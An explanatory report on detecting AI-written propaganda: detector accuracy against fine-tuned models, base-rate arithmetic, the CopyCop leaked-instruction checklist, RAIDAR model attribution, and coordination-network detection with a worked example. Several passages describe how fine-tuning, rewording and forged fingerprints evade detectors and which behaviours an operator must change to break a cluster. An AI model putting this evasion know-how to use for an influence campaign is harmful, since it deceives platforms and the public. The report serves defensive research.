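A defender will rarely have the operator's model, but could fine-tune a similar one and train a detector on its posts. Dawkins and colleagues also tested this. Detectors trained on an unaltered model's posts were nearly useless, with 50–56% accuracy on posts from fine-tuned models. Training on a different fine-tuned model's posts worked better. On posts from the small Llama fine-tuned on 800 tweets, a detector trained on that model's own posts scored 86.4%, and one trained on posts from the version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets scored 78.2%. On posts from GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets, accuracy was 71.9% for a detector trained on that model's own posts and 60–67% for detectors trained on posts from fine-tuned Llamas.

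The researchers concluded that these methods can't feasibly detect the text if the operator keeps the model private. Their accuracy figures are a little more encouraging, since the classifier kept much of its limited accuracy when they used a substitute model. But they had trained all their models on the same collection of tweets. A defender wouldn't know which posts an operator had used, so accuracy would probably fall further in practice.

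Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, took a similar approach in 17 languages. They had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, based on each person's earlier messages, and trained classifiers on the results. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written post higher than a random human one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

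The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.97 on imitations like those in its training data. On posts from real Twitter bots, the best result was 0.72, while Binoculars scored 0.55. Training on realistic imitations helped, but more than half of the advantage over guessing disappeared on real posts. The real bots had also revealed themselves by posting chatbot messages, so they probably belonged to careless operators.

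These models imitated people from instructions and examples, without fine-tuning. Such imitation may be enough to confuse some detectors. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that when a model imitates a personal style, features that normally indicate machine-written text can start to indicate human writing.

### Detection by writing style

Another defence uses software built to recognise authors. It turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts by the same writer, even on different topics. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) gave such a detector 100 samples of a model's normal writing. They then tested it on Reddit comments from versions of the model that they had trained to look human to other detectors.

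Training a model to evade one statistical test cut that test's AUC from 0.65 to 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The style detector's AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. A third detector used the same 100 samples as the style detector but compared meaning instead of style, and it scored only 0.66, so the style detector's advantage didn't come just from having samples.

Style detection has limits too. Rivera Soto and colleagues also built a system to imitate particular human authors, and every detector they tried failed on single texts from it. When they pooled more texts from the same source, the machine's writing became distinguishable from human writing again.

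It is unclear how well this would work on the fine-tuned tweets. The models in the main style test were trained to avoid detectors, while those in the Canadian study were trained to write like real people, which changes style more directly. Tweets are also usually shorter than Reddit comments. The defender also needs samples, and can produce them only after guessing which model the operator started from.

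### How many flags are correct

A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare machine-written posts are. Suppose a social network checks 100,000 posts, of which 1%, or 1,000, are machine-written. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of the 99,000 human posts, it raises 990 false alarms.

| Machine posts caught | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 990 | 45% |
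| 30% | 300 | 990 | 23% |
| 0.7% | 7 | 990 | 0.7% |

The catch rates are close to measured ones. GPTZero caught 77% of the posts from the unaltered 8-billion-parameter Llama at a 1% false alarm rate. The trained classifier caught 27% of the fine-tuned model's posts, and GPTZero caught 0.7%. In the last row, the network would find more machine-written posts by picking the same number of posts at random, since 1% of those would be machine-written.

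If the network deleted every flagged post, it would silence more people than bots even with the best of these detectors. Lowering the false alarm rate would help, but the detectors would then catch fewer bots.

### Judging accounts by 20 posts

A social network can do much better by judging whole accounts. Suppose the same 100,000 posts come from 5,000 accounts with 20 posts each. Fifty accounts post only machine-written text, and the other 4,950 post only human-written text. The network flags an account only if the detector flags at least three of its posts.

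With the 30% catch rate, machine accounts would average six flagged posts each, and human accounts would average 0.2. About 96% of machine accounts would have three or more flagged posts, compared with about 0.1% of human accounts. If the network flagged every account that reached three, it would flag about 48 machine accounts and five human ones. About 90% of its account flags would be correct, compared with 23% of flags on single posts.

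Many campaigns provide enough text for pooling. The bot network on X that used Dolphin, for example, averaged about 190 posts per account. But pooling can only strengthen an existing signal. At the 13% catch rate for fine-tuned GPT-4o, the same rule would catch only about half of the machine accounts. At GPTZero's 0.7%, it would flag a smaller share of machine accounts than of human ones.

The calculation also assumes that the detector's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one of a person's posts doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. They often aren't, because a person's writing style stays much the same from day to day. Suppose the detector wrongly flags half the posts of 2% of human users and no posts by the rest. Its average false alarm rate is still 1%, but nearly all of that 2% would have at least three flagged posts. The network would then accuse 99 real people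 instead of five, and only a third of its accusations would be correct.

Hans and colleagues cited a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48–76% of English essays by non-native writers. But the detector Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a similar group, whether or not someone had corrected the grammar.

Errors on machine accounts can also be correlated. If the detector catches every post from 30% of the machine accounts and none from the rest, it still catches 30% of their posts overall, but the network finds only 30% of the accounts. This could easily happen if several operators use different models.

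A network can test for these problems by running the detector on whole accounts it knows belong to real people, including people who write in a second language. It should count how many of those accounts the rule flags, instead of calculating the number from errors on single posts.

### What a detector result can prove

A high detector score means that a text resembles the machine-written texts or word choices the detector looks for. This makes machine authorship more likely, but how much more depends on the detector, the length of the text and how common machine-written text is on the site. A low score on a short post is very weak evidence that a person wrote it, because a cheaply fine-tuned model can produce posts that most detectors miss.

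A watermark is stronger evidence than an ordinary detector's result because human writing rarely contains the pattern by accident. Tests that count green-list tokens, the ones the watermark favors, have a known false alarm rate, but OpenStamp's score doesn't. A watermark would still identify only the model, which anyone could have downloaded. Ordinary detectors can't identify the model, so doing that without a watermark takes other methods.

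No detector can show that an account is part of an influence operation. Many honest people use AI to translate their posts, correct their grammar or put an argument more clearly, and Dawkins and colleagues warned against treating machine-written text as a problem in itself. A detector should also label an influence operation's posts as human-written if a paid commenter wrote them without AI.

Detectors are more useful for deciding where investigators should look first. Suppose a detector flags 40% of the replies from one group of accounts and 1% of other replies to the same politician. Chance is unlikely to explain such a difference. The group could be a bot network or immigrants who all use the same translation app. To tell them apart, investigators would have to look at how the accounts behave.

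## Tracing a campaign's text to the model that wrote it

Investigators can learn a lot from published text about what an operator asked a model to do, but much less about which model did it. The best public example is a French study of CopyCop's articles. The researchers recovered a set of editorial instructions from the articles, but their test to identify the model pointed to two rival model families.

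### Clues in the text

| Clue | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked instructions | What the operator wanted, and sometimes which articles the model rewrote | The model may have reworded or invented them |
| Repeated sentences | That websites share material or software | People also copy and paste |
| Formatting failures | How the publishing software works, and that nobody checks its output | Many models make the same mistakes |
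| A stated name or knowledge cutoff | A shortlist of models | Models often get both wrong |
| Statistical comparison | Which candidate's writing is most similar | The true model may not be among the candidates |

Investigators can try a statistical comparison on any text. The other clues appear only when an operator makes a mistake or reuses material.

### The PROPAGIA and SIPA collections

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROPAGIA, a collection of 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets. Recorded Future and VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, had already linked the sites to Storm-1516 and its CopyCop network, so the researchers didn't have to establish who ran them. PROPAGIA isn't a random sample, because the sites were going offline while the researchers were copying them.

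The researchers needed human-written articles on similar subjects for comparison. SIPA Ouest-France, a press group whose newspaper *Ouest-France* the campaign had impersonated, gave them access to its articles. They used software that compares articles by meaning to select 2,385 articles from 12 sources, published in the same period as PROPAGIA (December 2024 to December 2025).

The match is loose, and some topics consist mostly of articles from one collection. The collections also differ in author, purpose and publisher, and Icard and colleagues acknowledged that any of these could explain a difference between them.

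### What the leaked instructions revealed

The researchers had a language model search PROPAGIA for leaks. It flagged 238 articles, about 9% of the total, on 50 of the 84 sites:

- 115 contained comments on the task, such as a note that the original article didn't mention President Macron.
- 81 contained claims to be an expert of some kind, mainly on one website.
- 42 contained stray English.

These counts are approximate because the researchers didn't check the model's labels against human ones. The stray English is the weakest evidence. One example invites readers to subscribe to new posts by email. This is a stock line on WordPress sites, and some CopyCop sites use WordPress, so the line may have come from the website's software.

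The most informative leak was a ten-point checklist at the top of an article about Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell, in which the model had responded to each of its instructions. Some were about the rewriting, such as using French, changing the wording and leaving out the names of other media. The political instructions were to criticise Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, dwell on France's economic problems and write favourably about Putin. The last instruction was not to add people who weren't in the source.

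The operator seems to have written these instructions for articles in general. The model's output included a note that the point about the economy didn't apply because the source didn't mention the economy. The output also listed some of the outlets whose names the model had removed, including the magazine *Le Point*. These names give investigators a lead to the original material.

The checklist is the model's account of its instructions, so it may differ from the operator's wording and may be inaccurate. According to the checklist, the model added criticism of Zelensky and introduced nobody new. Both can be true only if the source on Epstein already mentioned Zelensky.

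Icard and colleagues concluded that the operator had applied fixed instructions throughout the collection. One checklist can't establish that, so they also looked for the instructions' effects in other articles. Quotations appeared in an average of 11% of sentences in PROPAGIA articles, compared with 32% in SIPA, which fits the instruction to leave out other media. PROPAGIA articles were also more subjective and more negative. But researchers had found similarly poor sourcing in propaganda that VIGINUM identified in 2023, so poor sourcing may be common in propaganda of this kind. Icard and colleagues didn't test the instructions about Putin or about adding people.

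### Repeated sentences

After removing duplicates, the researchers found that nearly 10% of PROPAGIA articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in SIPA. They treated this overlap as a second sign of machine generation.

The overlap between the articles is better evidence of recycling. A model that rewrites the same story twice usually words it differently, while a person or program that copies an article to a second site and changes a few lines produces this kind of overlap. The repetition helps show that the websites are connected, but it doesn't identify what wrote the articles.

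### The RAIDAR test

Recorded Future had suggested that CopyCop's articles came from uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3. Icard and colleagues tested this with RAIDAR, a method that Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Raidar*. It relies on the tendency of language models to change human writing more than machine writing when asked to improve it. RAIDAR has three steps:

1. Ask a model to rewrite the text.
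2. Count the fewest single-character changes that would turn the original into the rewrite.
3. Calculate the similarity, which is 1 − (changes / length of the longer text).

For example, if the longer version has 1,500 characters and the rewrite takes 450 changes, the similarity is 0.70. A higher score suggests that a machine wrote the original.

Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite the articles in both collections, using seven French prompts. This produced almost 250,000 rewrites and took about 670 hours of GPU time. They reasoned that if Llama 3 models wrote PROPAGIA, the same models should change it less than they changed SIPA.

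| Rewriting model | Family | Suspected beforehand? | Changed PROPAGIA less than SIPA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Dolphin 2.9 | Llama 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Lexi | Llama 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | No | Yes, by the most |
| Zephyr 7B | Mistral | No | Yes |
| Qwen2 7B | Qwen | No | No clear difference |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma | No | No, it changed PROPAGIA more |

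The researchers concluded that the result supports the involvement of Llama 3 and potentially Mistral. The support is fairly weak, because two of the four unsuspected models also passed, so an uninvolved model seems to have about an even chance of passing. On that rough estimate, a pass can at most double the odds that a model was involved. The three Llama models are also so closely related that their passes count for little more than one pass. The difference between the collections also explained only about 2% of the variation in articles' average scores.

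A more basic problem is that Mao and colleagues designed RAIDAR to detect machine-written text, not to identify the model that wrote it. With GPT-3.5 doing the rewriting, RAIDAR detected Llama 2's text better than GPT-3.5's in all three kinds of writing they compared. For abstracts of research papers, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 98 for Llama 2 and 82 for GPT-3.5. A model can therefore leave a text almost unchanged without having written it. Gemma's result is also awkward, because if PROPAGIA is machine-written, Gemma should have changed it less than SIPA, whichever model wrote it.

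RAIDAR also did worst on news of the six kinds of writing that Mao and colleagues tested, with an F1 of 60. *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) found that the score separating human from machine text often differs from one kind of writing to another. Some of the gap between PROPAGIA and SIPA may therefore reflect the difference between propaganda and ordinary news.

*A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2025) suggested that a model, when editing text, should change its own writing even less than other models' writing. The follow-up, *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026), reports that attributing news texts to whichever of six models made the fewest changes gave an average F1 of only 5 to 9. A program that named the same model every time would score about 5, so perhaps one model edits lightly, whichever model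 wrote the text.

Icard and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing how each model treated the two collections. But they didn't run their test on French articles known to come from each candidate model, which would have shown how often it identifies the right model family.

Other explanations are possible. All seven candidates were small models released in 2023 or 2024, so the Qwen2 result doesn't rule out a newer Qwen. Recorded Future's clue about the knowledge cutoff came from a US-themed site, and the French sites may have used another model. CopyCop could have changed models during the year, but the researchers couldn't see this because they analysed all the articles together. A language model very likely wrote most of PROPAGIA, and Llama 3 is a plausible candidate, but the text isn't enough to identify it as the model used.

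### Recognising a model family

Classifiers trained on labelled examples can do much better than RAIDAR. In the contest Roy and colleagues described, the best of 11 teams identified the six models with an F1 of 95. The middle team scored 57 and the worst 19. Every team could train on thousands of texts from the same six models, an advantage that investigators rarely have.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly accuracy falls as conditions get harder. Most of their tests used one model from each of eight families.

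| Test | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Full, unedited English answers | 81% | 12.5% |
| The same answers, paraphrased and without formatting or punctuation | 56% | 12.5% |
| Only 50 words of the paraphrased answers | 22–27% | 12.5% |
| Rewriting a given text | 36% | 12.5% |
| Training on one language, testing on another | 20–39% | 12.5% |
| Telling two Llama models apart | 61–72% | 50% |

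The rewriting result is the most relevant to CopyCop, which mostly rewrites other outlets' news. A model has less freedom when it rewrites a source text, so less of its own style comes through. The classifier was trained on other sets of prompts and might do better with more examples of rewriting. Modarres and colleagues tested English, Chinese and Persian but not French.

These classifiers also have to choose from a fixed list, so if the true model isn't on it, they pick the wrong one. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) reports strong results for distinguishing model families, but notes that prompts and sampling settings affect the results. Operators who run a model on a private machine control both. They could also mislead investigators by rewriting the text. Yuan, Chen and colleagues found in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026)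 that rewriting can make classifiers attribute text to a different model of the operator's choice.

### Whether fine-tuned models stay linked to their base

Investigators can usually trace a fine-tuned model to the model it came from, but they normally need access to the fine-tuned model itself.

If investigators have a model's weights, perhaps from a seized server, the link to its parent model can be very clear. In tests, Thakur and Khoury (2026, *Training Leaves Traces*) perfectly separated fine-tuned, merged and compressed descendants from unrelated models.

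Investigators who can only send a model questions can look for inherited patterns in its answers. *Stemma* (2026) found that related models preserve these patterns more strongly than unrelated ones. *TokenPrint* (2026) ranked 33 possible ancestors for each of four DeepSeek-R1 models built on Qwen. The true base ranked first for one model and second for the other three, behind a close relative each time. Model names can also confuse investigators, because an operator who uses "DeepSeek" may be running a modified Qwen. Investigators could in principle question an automated account that answers strangers, but the accounts in the X network never replied to anyone who answered them.

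Published text is much harder to trace to a model. Modarres and colleagues found that the more strongly they fine-tuned a model, the easier its writing was to tell from the base model's. A classifier trained only on the base model's text may therefore miss a heavily fine-tuned version.

The most rigorous test of text alone uses the order of a model's training data. Models remember best what they saw last, so their output should resemble late training examples slightly more than early ones. Fine-tuned descendants inherit this bias. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, developed two versions of the test:

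- One looks for phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data. It needs several hundred thousand tokens of text.
- The other repeats the last part of the training, perhaps 1%, with the data in a new order. It can work with a few hundred tokens but costs far more computing time.

Because developers shuffle training data at random, investigators can calculate the chance of a false match, which they can't do with an ordinary classifier. PROPAGIA contains about 660,000 tokens, possibly enough for the version of the test that needs less computation. But Meta hasn't published the training order of Llama 3, so only Meta could run the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues used research models with public training data, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a real campaign.

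They also found that independently trained models that learned from similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. A close resemblance in style is therefore weak evidence that one model was derived from another.

### What a leak or a model's name can't settle

Operators can remove leaks by checking articles before publishing them, as CopyCop may have done after its exposure in 2024, so text without leaks isn't evidence of a human author. Leaks also come mostly from careless operators, and probably from weaker models, so a list of models identified from leaks would overstate how common small uncensored ones are.

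Many operators can use the same popular open-weight model, so even a correct identification doesn't reveal who the operator is or where the model ran. A leaked model name may not identify the model's family either. Dolphin, for example, has versions built on both Llama and Mistral models, the two families that passed the RAIDAR test.

### Uses of attribution

Leaked instructions are often more useful than the model's name for linking websites. Many people run Llama 3, but few would give it the same ten instructions about Macron, Zelensky and Putin. If those instructions appeared on an unknown site, they would be strong evidence that the site is connected to CopyCop.

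An operator can also keep the same instructions when it changes models. CopyCop was already telling its software to attack Macron's government in early 2024, when it was apparently using OpenAI's models. Investigators can therefore track an operator across models by its habits.

Attribution can also help date a change of models. The model names leaked in the X network's replies, for example, show that it switched to Dolphin between early May and June 2024. For text without leaks, researchers could run a classifier on each month's articles and look for a sudden change in style. They wouldn't need to identify either model, but they would have to rule out a new prompt as the cause.

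Tracing text to a model can correct claims that an operator has moved to self-hosting. If a closed model such as Claude wrote a campaign's recent articles, the operator is still using a hosted service for at least some of its work. Style alone wouldn't prove this, because some open-weight models were trained on closed models' answers, but the provider could check its records.

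## What social platforms can detect without knowing the model

A social network can find an influence operation without knowing whether a person or a language model wrote the posts. The operation's accounts still have to register, log in, post, reply and repost, even if the operator moves from ChatGPT to a self-hosted model. Investigators look for coordination, meaning groups of accounts that do the same unusual things too often for chance to explain.

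### Signals of coordination

| Signal | Who can see it | Effect of rewording every post | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, login and device data | The platform | None | Relatives, colleagues and VPN customers share connections |
| Posting times | Anyone with the posts | None | People react to the same news |
| Shared links | Anyone with the posts | None | The article is popular |
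| Common targets of replies and reposts | Anyone with the posts | None | Supporters follow the same politicians |
| An account's pattern of replies, reposts and original posts | Anyone with the posts | None | Some people only reply |
| Similar text | Anyone with the posts | Exact matches disappear, but similar meanings may remain | People repeat slogans and news agency reports |

A platform's private data can connect accounts that never post about the same subject. But DiResta explained in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that Twitter might conclude from such data that a network operated from China and still not know who ran it or whether the government directed it.

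Reposts can help platforms detect a network because a better language model can't disguise them. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) mapped a network by who reposted and quoted whom over a year. Bots made most of the reposts of the network's "originator" accounts. The researcher Elise Thomas found the same arrangement in a pro-Trump network with AI-written posts, according to DW's *AI-driven bot network tried to help Trump win US election* (2024).

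An account's pattern of activity can also expose it. The 686 accounts that Linvill and Warren found posted nothing but replies to other people. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) represents an account's history as a string of letters, with a different letter for original posts, reposts and replies, and measures how well the string compresses. Automated accounts often have repetitive histories, which compress better. But operators can make these patterns less regular. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites recent evidence that coordinated accounts vary their posting intervals and imitate the language of genuine communities.

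Automated accounts sometimes expose one another. Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, identified at least 400 fake X profiles that posted about the Epstein files. Many drew their material from partisan sources, and when those sources began to disagree, the bots argued with each other.

### A standard algorithm, step by step

Many detectors build what *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) calls a latent coordination network, a map of accounts connected by similar behaviour. The usual procedure has six steps:

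1. List what each account did in a given period, such as the links it shared and the people it replied to.
2. Give rare actions more weight than common ones.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the strong ties.
5. Group the tied accounts into clusters.
6. Have a person review each cluster.

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, used a common formula for the weights. If *n* of *N* accounts performed an action, then:

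weight = ln(1 + *N*/*n*)

An account that performed the action several times gets that multiple of the weight. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

similarity = (sum of the products of their weights for each action) / (length of the first list × length of the second)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Accounts with nothing in common score 0, and accounts that do the same things in the same proportions score 1.

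Suppose 1,000 accounts are active. Accounts A, B and C belong to a campaign, and D belongs to a real user. Each account performs each of its actions once.

| Action | Accounts that did it | Weight | Who in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting the campaign's sentence | 12 | 4.43 | A, B, C |
| Linking to an obscure website | 10 | 4.62 | A, B |
| Replying to a little-known candidate | 20 | 3.93 | B, C |
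| Linking to a big news story | 500 | 1.10 | A, B, C, D |
| Replying to a football club | 100 | 2.40 | D |

Now a language model rewords the campaign's sentence for every account. Each version appears only once, so it can't link any accounts, and the analyst drops it. A and C then have only the big news story in common, and their similarity is 1.10² / (4.74 × 4.08), or 0.06.

| Pair | Same sentence copied | Every post reworded | Reworded, and no obscure link |
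|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| A and C | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| B and C | 0.79 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| A and D | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, all three campaign accounts are tied together when they post copied text. If the operator rewords the text, A and C are no longer tied to each other, but both are still tied to B, so all three stay in one cluster. If the operator also stops linking to the obscure website, A drops out of the cluster and looks more like the real user than like the other campaign accounts. To break up the cluster, the operator therefore has to change what the accounts do as well as what they write.

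### Similarity that chance can explain

B and C end with a perfect score because they have only two actions left and both match, which is weak evidence of coordination. Very active accounts can also look coordinated because they share many popular items by chance. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends and memes also make unconnected people act alike.

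Silva and colleagues compared each pair of accounts with 100,000 simulated pairs that were just as active but picked items at random, in proportion to their popularity. The p-value is roughly the share of simulated pairs that were at least as similar as the real pair. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, which is suspicious. The more active pair had a p-value above 0.9, meaning that most of its simulated pairs were at least as similar.

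One detection method uses reposts, hashtags and links and ignores wording, so a model that only rewrites sentences wouldn't affect it. A test of the method used nine sets of accounts that a platform had attributed to influence operations, mixed with ordinary accounts that posted about related topics. The best version had an average AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Results ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, whose accounts looked less coordinated than the ordinary accounts.

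These scores also leave out about half of the operations' accounts. An account needed at least ten relevant posts and ten different items that at least ten accounts had used to be included in the analysis. In one Iranian operation, only 227 of 2,519 accounts qualified. The analysis would completely miss a campaign of five accounts that share a private set of links.

### Tests on campaigns written by a language model

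In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much rewording helps an operator. They collected over a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars involving Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then added invented campaigns to the data, without posting anything on Telegram. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels written by Qwen2.5. Every channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed a fictional story.

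They tried 20 combinations of style, timing, size and links, and generated each campaign three times. Five detectors then ranked the channels by suspicion.

| What the detector compares | Condition that favours it | AUC | Harder condition | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | The same link in every post | 1.00 | No links | About 0.5 |
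| Posting times | All posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Reworded posts about a named, invented group | 0.86–0.93 | Only five channels | 0.63 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

The detector that compared meanings worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It performed much worse against quiet campaigns than its AUC suggests. When each channel made one campaign post a day, the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious included, on average, at most one from the campaign.

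An analyst could lower the threshold, but would then have to check many innocent channels. For the quiet campaign that was hardest to detect, a threshold that caught 80% of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. With ten campaign channels and 195 real ones, that means eight correct flags and about 32 false alarms.

The false alarms were also uneven. The detector flagged 29% of open-source intelligence channels and 27% of Iran-aligned channels, but only 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small. Still, channels that relay the same agencies resemble a campaign, so a platform that acted on these flags automatically would punish some political communities more than others.

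The researchers could use only public messages. Telegram could also compare logins and devices, which might expose a quiet campaign. But the invented channels had only two weeks of history, and a real operator might use accounts that had built up credibility for years.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) examined whether automated accounts coordinate without being told how. They simulated a social network of 50 agents and instructed ten of them to promote a candidate and a hashtag. Even when those ten didn't know who their teammates were, 82% of their reposts were of one another's posts, and the share rose to 96% when they did know. The similarity in what they reposted was 0.28 to 0.35, compared with 0.11 for the other agents.

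So agents may produce the patterns that detectors look for. But these agents' task was to spread a hashtag, and an operator could tell them to avoid each other. The researchers measured the patterns but didn't test whether a detector would catch the agents on a real network.

### Proposals for detecting AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warned about operators using AI swarms in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, later published in *Science*. They defined a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied language, adapt to people's responses, need little supervision and can work across platforms. The agent campaigns of 2026 had some of these features, but officials described the campaigns as crude.

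The paper's main proposals for detection are:

- Platforms would scan live activity continuously for unlikely patterns of coordination, and outsiders would audit the results.
- Researchers would release simulated swarms into artificial social networks to test the detectors.
- Users could turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm.
- Platforms would offer stronger verification that still let people post anonymously.
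- An international network of universities and other organisations would collect evidence and publish verified incident reports.

According to the paper, detection would not be foolproof, since a swarm could learn to imitate a genuine grassroots movement, but it is meant to make operations more expensive and discovery more likely. A platform that looks for coordination also doesn't have to decide which opinions are true.

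Testing detectors in simulations, as has been proposed, now looks less reliable. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts too. No detector worked on it, and even the one that compared meanings scored only 0.57 to 0.61, because the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than the real ones. Detectors on real platforms could face a milder form of this problem if more people let chatbots write their posts.

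Detectors can also wrongly flag ordinary channels that a campaign has persuaded. When ordinary channels in the simulation could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them repeated its story in their own words, and many of those were among the false alarms.

### X's 200,000 accounts

On August 27, 2026, X announced that it had identified a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, X said that 200 of them had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". Some blamed data centres for higher electricity prices, and others posted AI-generated cartoons of data centre owners getting rich.

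X didn't name any accounts or operators or explain how it had linked them. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that it was unclear what action X would take.

Darren Linvill searched data from suspended X accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, the search returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill found at least 59 accounts with no engagement, each suspended after two or three posts. Some of the posts had appeared in OpenAI's June report on "Data Center Bandwagon".

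X therefore seems to have caught these accounts well before OpenAI published its findings, and without needing to know that ChatGPT had written the posts. Two or three posts are too few for most coordination algorithms, including the one that Silva and colleagues tested. X probably relied on registration, login or device data, or on links to accounts it had already identified. An operator with a self-hosted model would have left the same traces.

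The case is therefore good evidence for detection by behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often such detection succeeds. Linvill searched for accounts that X had suspended, so the search couldn't show how many X had missed. X also hasn't explained what the other 199,800 accounts were doing, and they may have been sending ordinary spam.

The accounts had little effect on how Americans feel about data centres. A University of Pennsylvania survey in August found that 61% opposed new ones in their area. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen of Chinese propaganda on this subject came from a technology company with a "vested interest" in building data centres.

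### What location labels revealed

In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where each account appears to operate. The labels rely mainly on network addresses, so changing language models doesn't affect them, although a VPN can. Fortune (2025) reported that NewsGuard had found popular accounts supposedly run by politically engaged Americans but based in Eastern Europe, Asia or Africa.

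A foreign location doesn't prove that an account belongs to an influence operation. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) suggested money as another possible motive, since X pays large accounts a share of its revenue. X's location labels also contained mistakes, including one that placed the American author Hank Green in Japan.

*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) compares 4,100 politically interested accounts whose claimed US location matched X's location label with 4,100 whose claim didn't. Before the labels appeared, the mismatched accounts posted more scams, cryptocurrency promotion and misleading content. They didn't lean further left or right than the others, so money was probably the motive for many of them.

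Over the next 14 weeks, the labels reduced posting by the mismatched accounts by 13.1% relative to the others. The drop was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia. There was no clear change for accounts in Europe, more of which may belong to Americans who have moved. Reposts and replies per post didn't change detectably. The label is on the profile page, so most readers probably never saw it, but the account owners knew it was there.

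Location labels also put honest users at risk, including exiled dissidents, who may have more reason than propagandists to hide where they are. Human Rights Watch warned in *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) about privacy violations and about governments that pursue critics abroad.

### Why reach matters more than authorship

Influence operations had trouble finding an audience before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. That October, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's content on Twitter in 2016, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

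Using AI to write posts does not attract more views without an established account to publish them. The clearest comparison is Rybar's six tweets from a single ChatGPT prompt, whose view counts seemed to depend mostly on who posted them. The X accounts that posted about data centres wrote in good English and supported a popular cause, but apparently nobody saw their posts.

None of these cases is a controlled experiment, and good writing can help an operator reach an audience, as it did with the editors who published "Bogus Bylines". But a platform has more to gain from finding the few fake accounts with real followers than from working out which of a million unread posts a machine wrote. It should also remove new fake accounts before they build a following.

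### Who can still check

Outside researchers used to examine many of the platforms' findings. Between 2019 and 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations, often with data from the platforms. DiResta recalls that sometimes the most important finding was that an alarming network had no audience.

Much of that system is gone. By early 2024, X had largely stopped sharing information on such networks with other companies, according to *The Washington Post*. The Stanford researchers found accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China. The observatory has since closed. The US government also defunded the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, though a department contractor has recently advertised for researchers to do similar work. DiResta helped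 run the observatory and has a stake in this argument, but X's announcement supports it. Linvill also had to use a hashtag to reconstruct what Twitter would once have shared.

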